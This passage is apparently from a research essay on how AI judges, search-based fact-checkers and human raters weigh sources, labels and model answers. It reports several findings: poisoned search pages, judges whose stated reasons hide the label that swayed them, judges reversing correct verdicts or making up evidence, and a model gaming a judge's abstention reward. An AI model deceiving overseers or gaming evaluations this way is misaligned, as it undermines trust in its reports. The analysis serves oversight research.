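Filtering made almost no difference, and weighting made all three models worse. Adding background helped all three, but only by eight claims out of 287 for Llama, two for Qwen and seven for Mistral. Asking the models to reason before answering changed the scores by about as much. Ge and colleagues describe a ten-point gain in Llama's F1 score on the larger set, but with this simple prompt the gain was only two or three points.

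Accuracy alone would have been misleading here, because the correct answer was "no" for 82.2% of the 287 claims, and a system that always answered "no" would have matched that figure. The most accurate of the plain methods, which had the model answer from each passage separately and then took a majority vote, got 82.9% right. Its F1 score of 49 suggests that it did little more than answer "no" to every claim.

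Weighting probably failed because a credible outlet doesn't always have the passage that answers the question. A respected newspaper may mention a subject in passing while an obscure site covers it in detail, and a higher score for the newspaper can push the useful passage out of the top five. Filtering can also remove a misleading page that explains what a claim is about. Giving the model the outlet's description with the passage seems to have worked better because the model can consider how trustworthy the source is and still check what the passage says.

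The ratings were another weak point. Many outlets had none, so the researchers had a language model search for information and write the missing descriptions, but this brought no clear improvement. In one case it described a campaigning blog, Tax Research UK, as highly reliable, and the model's answer followed the blog rather than the fact-checking charity Full Fact. People were not much better at judging outlets. The annotators rated about 95% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, although the journalists had rated about 30% of them unreliable.

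CONFACT is still good evidence that information about sources can help when pages conflict, but the effect is small. The three models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so stronger models might make better use of the descriptions. But GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the smaller models.

### Which sources models favour

Signs of quality had little effect on which sources earlier models believed. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage's answer the model adopted. Adding scientific references to a passage made no difference or made it less convincing. Adding a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question helped much more. The researchers left out web addresses and dates, so the experiment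 shows how models responded to a page's text, not to its publisher.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the publisher's influence. They gave 13 models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They then attached an invented source to each table and measured how much the probability of each version changed. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers also had more influence.

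This order is a sensible default, but repeating a table could overturn it. In one test, a government agency contradicted a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models switched to the user's version, shifting by an average of 30 points. The shift was similar, at 34 points, when the two tables came from different users. But when the researchers put both usernames above a single table, the shift was only six points and the models stayed with the government, so the number of people who agreed mattered much less than the number of times the text appeared.

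A careful judge should do nearly the opposite, since a repeated table adds no more evidence than another follower of Goldman's guru. Instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it. Training a small model to respond to repeated tables as it had to single ones worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

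Since the facts were invented and equally plausible, the experiment can't show whether favouring governments makes models more accurate. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. A shared origin is harder to spot in real pages, because two articles with the same origin seldom match word for word.

### Pages that share an origin

News sites reprint agency reports, and a company can turn one press release into a blog post, a review and a forum comment. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, studied the effect of grouping such pages by origin before a model reads them. In their main experiment, models received the same 160 words from one document either as one item, which they call a record, or as four. Splitting the text moved four small models 10 to 33 percentage points towards the document's answer.

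The opposite mistake did about as much harm. When the researchers merged four records from separate sources, those sources lost 9 to 32 points of influence. A system that groups pages too loosely would therefore undercount genuine agreement.

Some of this may be due to layout, since four records have more headings and labels than one. With layout and length held equal, the effects were between 0.6 and 13 points. The results were less consistent for rewritten copies. The researchers wrote four texts in different styles from one promotional brief for an invented product. Presenting them as four records helped the product by 10 to 27 points with three of the models but hurt it by 4 points with the fourth.

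Grouping pages by source depends on knowing where each page got its information, which the text doesn't always show. Two newspapers may print the same rainfall figure because each measured it or because one copied the other, and if the articles would read the same either way, no program can tell which happened from the text alone. The grouping can also differ from claim to claim, since the newspapers may share a source for the rainfall but have sent their own reporters to count the flooded houses.

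Wang and colleagues try to limit the effect of repetition without considering where documents come from. They give each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies can then revise their answers over several rounds. This improved results on existing tests of ambiguous questions and of misinformation. But on a new test that combined the two, accuracy still fell when one answer had many more supporting documents than another.

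### Where a good rating misleads

A reputable page can be out of date. Wan and colleagues found one page reporting that the number of Florida panthers had plummeted and another reporting that it was rising again. Both may have been accurate when they were published. Rating the publisher doesn't show which page is current, and a system that ignores dates may choose an old page from a famous institution over a recent one from a local wildlife group.

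A page with little standing can also be right. Yao and colleagues point out that a specialist academic blog may have a lower PageRank than a general news site even if its coverage of the subject is far more expert, and that some official sites score poorly because few pages link to them. If the news site is wrong, a strict filter can remove the only correct page and leave the model with no sign that sources disagreed.

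Anyone with a website can also write a page specifically for AI systems to find. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran more than 6,000 tests on 13 models to study how search agents turn such content into claims or recommendations that users are expected to trust. In one kind of attack, the planted pages replace the top three search results. Ratings of established outlets offer some protection, because a newspaper's reputation is hard to gain quickly. They help less with subjects that no established outlet covers, such as a new product, because every page the search returns may be unrated.

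### A judge that checks claims by searching

All of this applies to an AI judge that searches the web to check another model's claims. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues note that existing tools of this kind often treat everything they retrieve as a single body of evidence, and may count a claim as supported if any one document supports it. In their example, each of an answer's six claims has at least one supporting document, so a standard tool would give the answer full marks, even though other documents contradict four of the claims.

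If a judge accepts any claim that at least one page supports, searching more can make it less accurate. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of supporting a given false claim, independently of the others. A judge that reads one page accepts the claim 10% of the time, and a judge that reads ten accepts it 65% of the time. Planting a single page could be enough to get a false claim accepted. Rejecting every claim that any page contradicts would make the judge wrongly reject true claims in the same way.

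Liu, Halfaker and colleagues instead compare each claim with each document separately and flag the claims on which documents disagree, though a flag doesn't show which side is right. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly classified 93% of 2,293 examples as containing a conflict or not. The researchers checked 50 of its apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the labels, so the true accuracy is probably higher.

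The abscess question shows how much the next step can matter. Suppose that a judge is checking the AI's recommendation of a drain and finds six pages. A surgical society's guideline recommends a drain, while five health websites recommend antibiotics alone. Pages like the guideline are right 85% of the time on such questions and the websites 60% of the time. If the judge treats all six as independent and has no prior view, the odds are

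drain : antibiotics = (0.85/0.15) : (0.60/0.40)⁵ = 5.7 : 7.6

which gives the drain a 43% chance of being right, so the judge marks a correct answer wrong. If the judge discovers that all five websites rewrote the same article, they count once. The odds become 5.7 to 1.5, and the chance rises to 79%. Knowing that the guideline was the better source was not enough to get the right verdict, because the judge also had to know that the other five were really one. And if the five had in fact reached their conclusions separately, merging them would have been the mistake.

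A judge that can't tell where the pages came from could decline to give a verdict. Hossain and colleagues built a system that answers directly when the evidence agrees, describes the disagreement when there is one, and abstains when the evidence is too weak. On a set of ambiguous questions, it gave unsupported answers about 35% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method. These responses are useful to someone who wants information, but a judge used in training has to give some reward even to an answer it can't judge. If that reward is higher than the reward for a wrong answer, a model can gain by replacing claims that a search would refute with claims on which web sources disagree.

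## AI judges shown who wrote an answer

An AI judge marking the abscess answer sees the answer and the pages it retrieves. The software may also add a label saying that a surgeon or another AI wrote the answer. Researchers test the label's effect by changing only the label and counting how often the verdict changes. The labels are usually invented, so they contain no real information about the answer's quality.

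In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how six AI judges respond to labels saying who wrote an answer. Each judge read two answers to the same question, followed by sentences such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." It picked the better answer and gave a short reason, then saw the same pair with the labels swapped. A hundred pairs came from the Reddit forum that supplied WebGPT's questions, and another hundred were pieces of creative writing.

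The effect is the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer when the two answers' labels are swapped. If a judge picks the first answer in 59 of 100 pairs when it is labelled "expert" and the other "unknown source", but in only 41 when the labels are swapped, the effect is 18 points. GPT-4o showed an effect of this size on the Reddit questions. It also favoured "human" over "unknown" by 7 points and "AI" over "unknown" by 4. Marioriyad and colleagues summarise the order of preference as expert, human, AI, unknown.

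Effects were generally larger for creative writing:

| Judge | "Human" over "AI" | "Written in 2025" over "1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

This makes sense, because a judge comparing two stories has no facts to check and may rely on whatever other information it has. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama favoured "human" over "AI" by only 6 or 7 points. For any one judge, a gap that small could be chance, since "male" and "female" labels, which had no consistent effect, also produced gaps of up to 6 points. But the gap was in the same direction for all four judges.

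### Reasons that leave out the label

The judges almost never mentioned the human and AI labels in their reasons. Gemma favored stories labeled "human" by 45 points but mentioned the label in only 1.5% of its explanations. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label. Someone auditing these judges by reading their reasons would have found little sign that the labels influenced them.

The judges had room for only a brief reason, which may explain some of the omissions. It doesn't explain why Qwen mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the Reddit questions, when that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A judge's reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether a label affected its choice, and a developer who wants to know has to change the label and check whether the choice changes.

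Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The conditions either named no author or attributed the statement to an AI model or a type of person, such as "a person from China". With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics.

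In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The label did not concern expertise, and a judge's developer might not think to test it.

### When the endorser is wrong

These experiments show that labels change verdicts, but not whether the verdicts get worse. Researchers need questions with known answers to test that. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one on algebra, one on law and two on medicine. A model saw each question once on its own and eight times with an added line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." The endorser had one of four levels of expertise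 (from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, for instance) and was either right or wrong.

More senior endorsers generally had more influence. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of the questions in one medical dataset correctly on its own. Its score rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. With the wrong endorsement, it was also more confident in its answers than with no endorsement. A first-year student's endorsement of the right answer did not raise the score, and endorsement of a wrong one lowered it by 2 points.

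The pattern was less clear elsewhere. In algebra, the same model lost 21 points when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer and 23 when a professor did. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they read off each model's probabilities for the options, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason through the question. Some of the baseline scores also look too low, since Qwen-2.5-14B did 11 to 19 points better at algebra after a wrong endorsement than after none. The models were all fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

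It's tempting to read the fall from 54% to 19% as proof that the model should have ignored the physician. But the experiment made the physician wrong as often as right. Suppose a real physician is right 90% of the time, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the questions. The model's accuracy would then be

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 19% = 85%

compared with 54% if it ignored the physician. In fact the endorsements would help as long as the physician was right more than about 48% of the time. A judge this weak is better off deferring.

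Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect from inside the model. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions in each field, in styles ranging from a high-school student's to a professor's, with no label saying who the author was. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, and averaged them for each style. The difference between the averages is a *steering vector*:

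v = average activation (professor's style) − average activation (student's style)

Subtracting this vector while the model read a misleading endorsement made the expert less influential, and adding it made low-status endorsers more persuasive. The effect was largest in the middle layers. The published test of subtraction used wrong endorsements, so it's unclear how much good advice the steered model would also reject. For a model that gains 31 points from a reliable physician, the loss from rejecting good advice could easily outweigh the benefit of resisting bad advice.

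### Judges that have already checked

A judge has less reason to defer to a source when it has checked the work itself. Developers now give many AI judges tools to run code, open files and query databases, assuming that a judge with its own evidence won't need to rely on anyone's word. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using four judges and five sets of tasks that AI agents had attempted. Each judge assessed every attempt three times without a note and three times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own.

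The false note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on every set of tasks, and up to 40% in the worst case. In one task, an agent had to move a database. Without the note, one judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave the work 0.99 out of 1. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

Brown and colleagues used another AI model to compare each judge's behaviour with and without the note. In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges did what the judge did in the database case. They investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. The smaller judges varied more. Some stopped at the first sign that the expert was right, and some made up evidence.

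A real expert might have noticed a requirement that the judge missed, so some doubt is reasonable. But once the judge has the decisive evidence, the expert's opinion should add little. These judges checked the content but then gave that check too little weight.

When the researchers tested different wordings on one of the Claude judges, a note that named a source but made no claim had little effect, about the same as meaningless text of the same length. Among notes that made a claim, those from a domain expert had the most influence and those from an earlier AI judge had the least. Confident wording also made notes more influential, but even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

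The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in when they investigated longer, while the other two were less likely to. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that more investigation doesn't protect a judge. But the correlations are weak, and difficult tasks may cause both long investigations and doubt.

### People and AI judges reading the same answers

AI judges may have picked up these habits from people. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, gave 40 people without medical training and eight AI judges answers to health questions. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others, and the researchers labelled each one "human authored" or "AI-generated" regardless of who wrote it. The people's average trust ratings, out of five, were:

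| Actual author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised people's trust by 0.13 points on average, and the AI judges also gave higher ratings to answers with that label. The text mattered more than the label, at least for the people, who trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points more than the professionals'. All eight AI judges also preferred GPT-4o's answers. A label effect can therefore be statistically clear and still too small to hide a modest difference between answers. Higher trust doesn't mean higher accuracy, and the study doesn't show which answers deserved more trust.

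Eye-tracking showed that the people looked more at the label when an answer was labeled as human-written, and more at the answer itself when it was labeled as AI-written. So a label that lowers trust may help by getting people to read more carefully.

Sun and colleagues measured *attention*, the weight a model gives to each piece of text when it computes its output, in six open-weight models. The models gave more attention per word to the label than to the answer, and more to the human label than to the AI one. This resembles the human pattern, but the comparison is weak because a placebo label reading "[TAG]" attracted the most attention of all, which is unlikely to mean that the models trusted it most. The researchers treat attention as a correlate, not an explanation.

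AI judges don't always follow labels as much as people do. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to judge online comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more likely to fall for a fallacy when the comment was labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help. The judgments of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were comparatively stable across labels. A fallacy is in the comment itself, so a capable model can probably find it without knowing who wrote the comment. That may be why the label mattered less here than it did for judgments of a story's quality.

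*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that, when judging literary style, people and AI models both favoured passages labelled as human-written. The preference persisted when the other passages were labelled "written by an award-winning AI", and when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

### Citations that made models doubt

A citation is another authority cue, and it's reasonable to expect it to work like an expert's endorsement. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested this with 220,564 prompts. The prompts paired true and false claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge with real and fabricated citations, and each claim also appeared without a citation. The study tested seven models, three on the full set and four on a sample of 15,000 prompts, and used another AI model to mark the responses.

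Averaged over true and false claims, citations raised the error rate of every model. The worst combination was a true claim with a fabricated citation. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase, of 22 points, and these are the figures for the four models tested only on the sample:

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 37% |
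| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% |

Khurana and colleagues describe this as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority, but the authority supported those facts. A model that deferred to citations would accept more claims, whether true or false. It would therefore make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, which none of the seven models did.

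Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly the reverse. If each error is a wrong verdict on the claim, a fabricated citation lowered its acceptance rate from 68% to 53% for true claims and from 17% to about 10% for false ones. Llama and GPT 5.4 mini also made fewer errors on false claims with a fabricated citation. All three models seem to have become less likely to accept any claim, true or false. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which looks more like confusion than deference.

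Suspicion was often justified, because about half the citations came from a different field to the claim, and a citation counted as "real" if the publication existed, whether or not it supported the claim. A reader has reason to be suspicious of a legal ruling credited to a medical journal, for example. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims with legal citations and 36% of those with citations from other fields. Mismatched citations can't explain all the errors, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally badly with citations from any field.

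The citation results contradict the expert-label results less than they first appear to. "A physician thinks the answer is B" is a clear endorsement, and the model can tell it is false only by answering the question. A fabricated or irrelevant citation, however, may itself look wrong.

A made-up article in a famous journal was no more harmful than one in an obscure journal. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers of prestige, and each model's error rate varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, with no consistent order. This seems to conflict with Mammen and colleagues, who found an effect of seniority, and with Schuster and colleagues, who found a preference for larger newspapers when sources disagreed.

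Journal names may have little effect on the models, but an overall error rate can also hide an effect. If a famous journal led a model to accept ten more true claims and ten more false ones in every hundred, the model's error rate would stay the same. The prestige comparison can't rule this out if it combined true and false claims, as it appears to. Mammen and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting right and wrong endorsements separately.

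### One paper under two names

A name can also sway human experts, even when their job is to examine the content. The economist Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a research associate at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a journal editor sent the paper to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither.

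The cleanest comparison comes from 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before they saw any name:

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended minor revision or acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also led reviewers to rate the paper higher on whether its data supported its conclusions, which they could have judged from the paper itself. The reviewers had no obvious personal motive to favor him, because the authors would never learn who had reviewed the paper. Huber and colleagues think many reviewers automatically assumed a laureate's paper was good.

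Other reviewers saw the author's name in the invitation. They were more likely to agree to review the paper when the name was Smith's, but those who agreed when it was Inoua's were more lenient than average. As a result, Inoua did not do significantly worse under his own name than anonymously, while Smith kept his advantage. The experiment covers one paper and one very famous author, so an ordinary professor's name probably has a smaller effect.

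Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of AI reviewers in *Prestige over merit*, attaching randomly chosen author identities to high-quality manuscripts from several sciences. Showing the identities reduced the AI reviewers' recommendations to reject by about 25% of their average rate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 53% drop in human reviewers' rejections when they saw Smith's name instead of the anonymous version, because the AI reviewers saw a mixture of prestigious and less prestigious authors.

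Reviewers may have been rational to think better of a paper by Smith, since a long record of good papers is evidence about the next one. But the editor already knew who had written it and wanted the reviewers' opinion of the paper itself. If that opinion partly reflects Smith's reputation, an editor who also considers the reputation counts it twice.

A developer can also count an author's record twice when an AI judge sees who wrote an answer. Suppose surgeons' answers are right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. A judge that can't see the author finds the reasoning in one surgeon's answer weak, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge that can see the author may take the surgeon's record into account and report 67%. A developer who thinks this judgment is based on the content alone will multiply the odds by four again and get 8 to 1, or 89%.

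### Hiding the label

*Blind judging*, in which the judge doesn't see who wrote or endorsed an answer, avoids this double counting. Huber and colleagues recommend it for journals, and Sun and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) also recommend it in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge each other's blog posts. Labeling a post "Claude" raised its scores and labeling it "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it. False labels changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points.

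Leaving the labels in and correcting the scores afterwards is less reliable than removing the labels. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a label's effect on the score depends on the document as well as the judge. For example, Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model. Subtracting an average effect would therefore leave some scores too high and others too low.

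Blind judging works only if the answer itself doesn't indicate who wrote it. A model can write "in my twenty years as a surgeon," and software that removes labels may miss it. Style is harder to remove. Mammen and colleagues made their steering vector from style alone, yet subtracting it weakened the effect of labels. This suggests that the model they tested represents expert-sounding prose and expert labels in similar ways, so a judge that never sees the word "professor" may still be influenced by an answer that sounds as if a professor wrote it.

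Another option is to run each evaluation twice, once with the source shown and once without it, as the University of Zurich suggests in *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, its announcement of Germani and Spitale's study. If the verdicts differ, the source label is probably the reason, but the developer still has to decide which verdict to use.

The blind verdict is sometimes the worse one. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the small DeepSeek model's answers with and without the endorsement would differ on about 41% of the medical questions, and the physician would be right in about 85% of those cases. A developer who always used the blind answer would get 54% accuracy overall instead of 85%. For the judge that had counted the 200 rows, the blind verdict is the better one, because it rested on evidence that the expert's note gave no reason to doubt.

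The best reply to the case for blind judging is that a label can be legitimate evidence, particularly for a judge that can't check the content. Most of the experiments assign labels at random or make them deliberately misleading, so they show that labels influence judges but can't show that judges would do better without accurate labels. Brown and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tried simple ways of making judges resist the expert's note. Their methods prevented some harmful reversals but also caused judges to reject notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

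A developer can use a real expert's opinion without showing it to the judge. The judge grades the answer blind, and the developer records the expert's verdict separately, then combines the two, weighting each by its past accuracy. As with other authority cues, this works only if the expert has read the answer and the model in training can't write the approval itself.

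## Raters who defer to the model they are checking

The most knowledgeable adviser available to human raters is usually the model whose answers they are marking. A rater who simply believes the model gives the developer no information about its mistakes. In 2022, the first trial of the sandwiching design suggested that people could avoid this by questioning the model closely. Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and these people did better than both the assistant and people working alone.

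One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other set, QuALITY, asked about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants could see the story but had only five minutes per question, too little time to read it. All the questions had four options.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
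| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |

In their notes, participants recommended asking the assistant for specific facts before asking it for an answer. They also occasionally reset the chat to see whether it would repeat its claims. Both practices look like content checking.

The trial was small, with four people working on each set. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group, who had done better alone than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do when supervising a model on questions only it can answer. On the exam questions, the assistant raised people's confidence from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underrating their accuracy to slightly overrating it.

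### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts to examine what people had achieved by questioning the model. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. The longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8, in a repeat of the trial with a stronger model.

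Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often followed a much simpler strategy, which was to answer the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accept the model's. The transcripts don't prove this. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so questioning could have helped and still gone along with lower accuracy. But the simple strategy would have been enough to produce the result. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is wrong on a share e of those, then

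gain over the model alone = k × e

Someone who knows 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, which is what people scored alone. If the model is right 57% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer, the strategy should score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75.5%

and the real figure was 75.4%. So close a match is partly luck, because people and models tend to find the same questions easy, and good prompting made the model more accurate than 57%. Still, people could have reached their score without catching a single mistake on a question they couldn't already answer.

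The strategy gets worse as models improve. Suppose the rater knows the answers to 430 out of 1,000 questions. The 2022 model would get about 184 of those wrong and 244 of the others, so the rater would catch 184 of its 428 mistakes, or 43%. Now suppose a stronger model is wrong on 1% of the questions the rater knows and 20% of the rest. The rater would catch about 4 mistakes and approve 114. Any method of checking adds less when there are fewer mistakes to find, but here the share of mistakes caught also falls, from 43% to under 4%.

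On the story questions, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that "answer if you know" was little use because nobody knew the stories in advance. People did have the text, though, and one participant's most reliable method was to ask the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then look it up in the story. By the same arithmetic as before, the expected score was 72%, and people scored 77%. I wouldn't put much weight on a five-point difference from four people, but I think QuALITY is the better evidence that laypeople can supervise a model that knows more than they do. It is also the easier case, because the proof was in the text and in plain English.

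### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few laypeople could answer. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two options, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but could not search the web. The researchers had asked the model each question beforehand, and gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. They told everyone that the model was right most of the time but not always, and taught them the questioning methods from the 2022 trial.

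Half of the people also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they started chatting.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People chatting with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

A score of 55% with two options suggests that people knew about one answer in ten. If they had answered when they knew and deferred to the model otherwise, they would have scored about 77%. People scored lower than that, and those who only chatted scored clearly lower than if they had accepted all of the model's answers. The difference between the two groups' scores could be due to chance.

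The longer version gives enough detail to work out where people went wrong. Each person had one question that the model had got wrong beforehand, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% means that they missed about 100 of the 576 that the model had got right. People therefore lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the model's answer.

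But these people caught 37% of the model's mistakes, so although they scored lower, their verdicts would be more useful for training than those of a rater who defers to the model.

The 37% somewhat overstates their skill. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so a person could have been right just by believing it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a skilled deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

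Reading arguments for both answers helped people on the questions that the model had got wrong and did not clearly hurt them on the others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is encouraging for debate, which is a longer and more adversarial version of the same idea.

### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well enough on a small version of the task. Over several weeks they answered 48 questions from similar fields, for $17.50 each. For each question, they first recorded how likely they thought each of the two answers was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI help. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions, and people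 again knew that it was usually but not always right.

About half of the participants also got research guidance from GPT-4, which consisted of six questions to look into. On one item, participants chose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about being able to do nothing but cry at a funeral. The two options differed by one word, and GPT-4 had explained that one word meant "cry" and the other "scream". The guidance suggested looking up both words. A layperson can do that in a minute with an online dictionary, so participants with the guidance had a fair chance to check the content.

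People with the guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to conclude that the AI's answers held the best researchers back. Still, the model's reasoned answers, which were right three times in four, seem to have added almost nothing to what people found by themselves.

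People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research. This happened even on the 12 questions where GPT-4 was wrong, though the increase was smaller. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent it. The guidance didn't make people warier of wrong answers, and it made them slightly less confident in right ones. This may be partly because the guidance was mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

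### Finding nothing against the answer

The participants' explanations show how research could increase their confidence in a wrong answer. One followed all the suggestions on a medical question, found no "information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI was right. This participant believed they had checked the answer, whereas another knowingly deferred to the AI because they couldn't follow the law involved and the AI was right more often than not.

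Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could be involved. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 5% of its right answers.

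| Chance that the search exposes a wrong answer | Chance the AI is right if the search finds nothing | Chance the AI is right if it finds a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 43% |
| 80% | 93% | 16% |

A layperson with 20 minutes and an unfamiliar legal question is probably closer to the first row, where finding nothing should barely change their mind. The participant who put the probability at 100% on the medical question reasoned as if their search had been far better than the one in the second row.

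Raters who weighed the evidence correctly would become less confident in wrong answers on average, even with the poor search. Four in five searches would raise their confidence from 75% to 78%, but the rest would lower it to 43%, for an average of 71%. In the experiment, raters' average confidence in wrong answers went up. Bias is a natural explanation, but it may not be the full one, because there were only 12 wrong answers and the pages people found may have been misleading in the same way as GPT-4's training data.

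Professionals take similar shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The tests, like the web searches, may not have covered the faulty part. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that hearing from a single AI adviser could leave people wrong but more confident.

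A developer could ask raters to do their research before they see the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI did worse together when the AI answered first. Suppose a rater is right 73% of the time, a model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they reach the same answer, it has an 89% chance of being right. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if the rater started with the model's answer and looked for problems.

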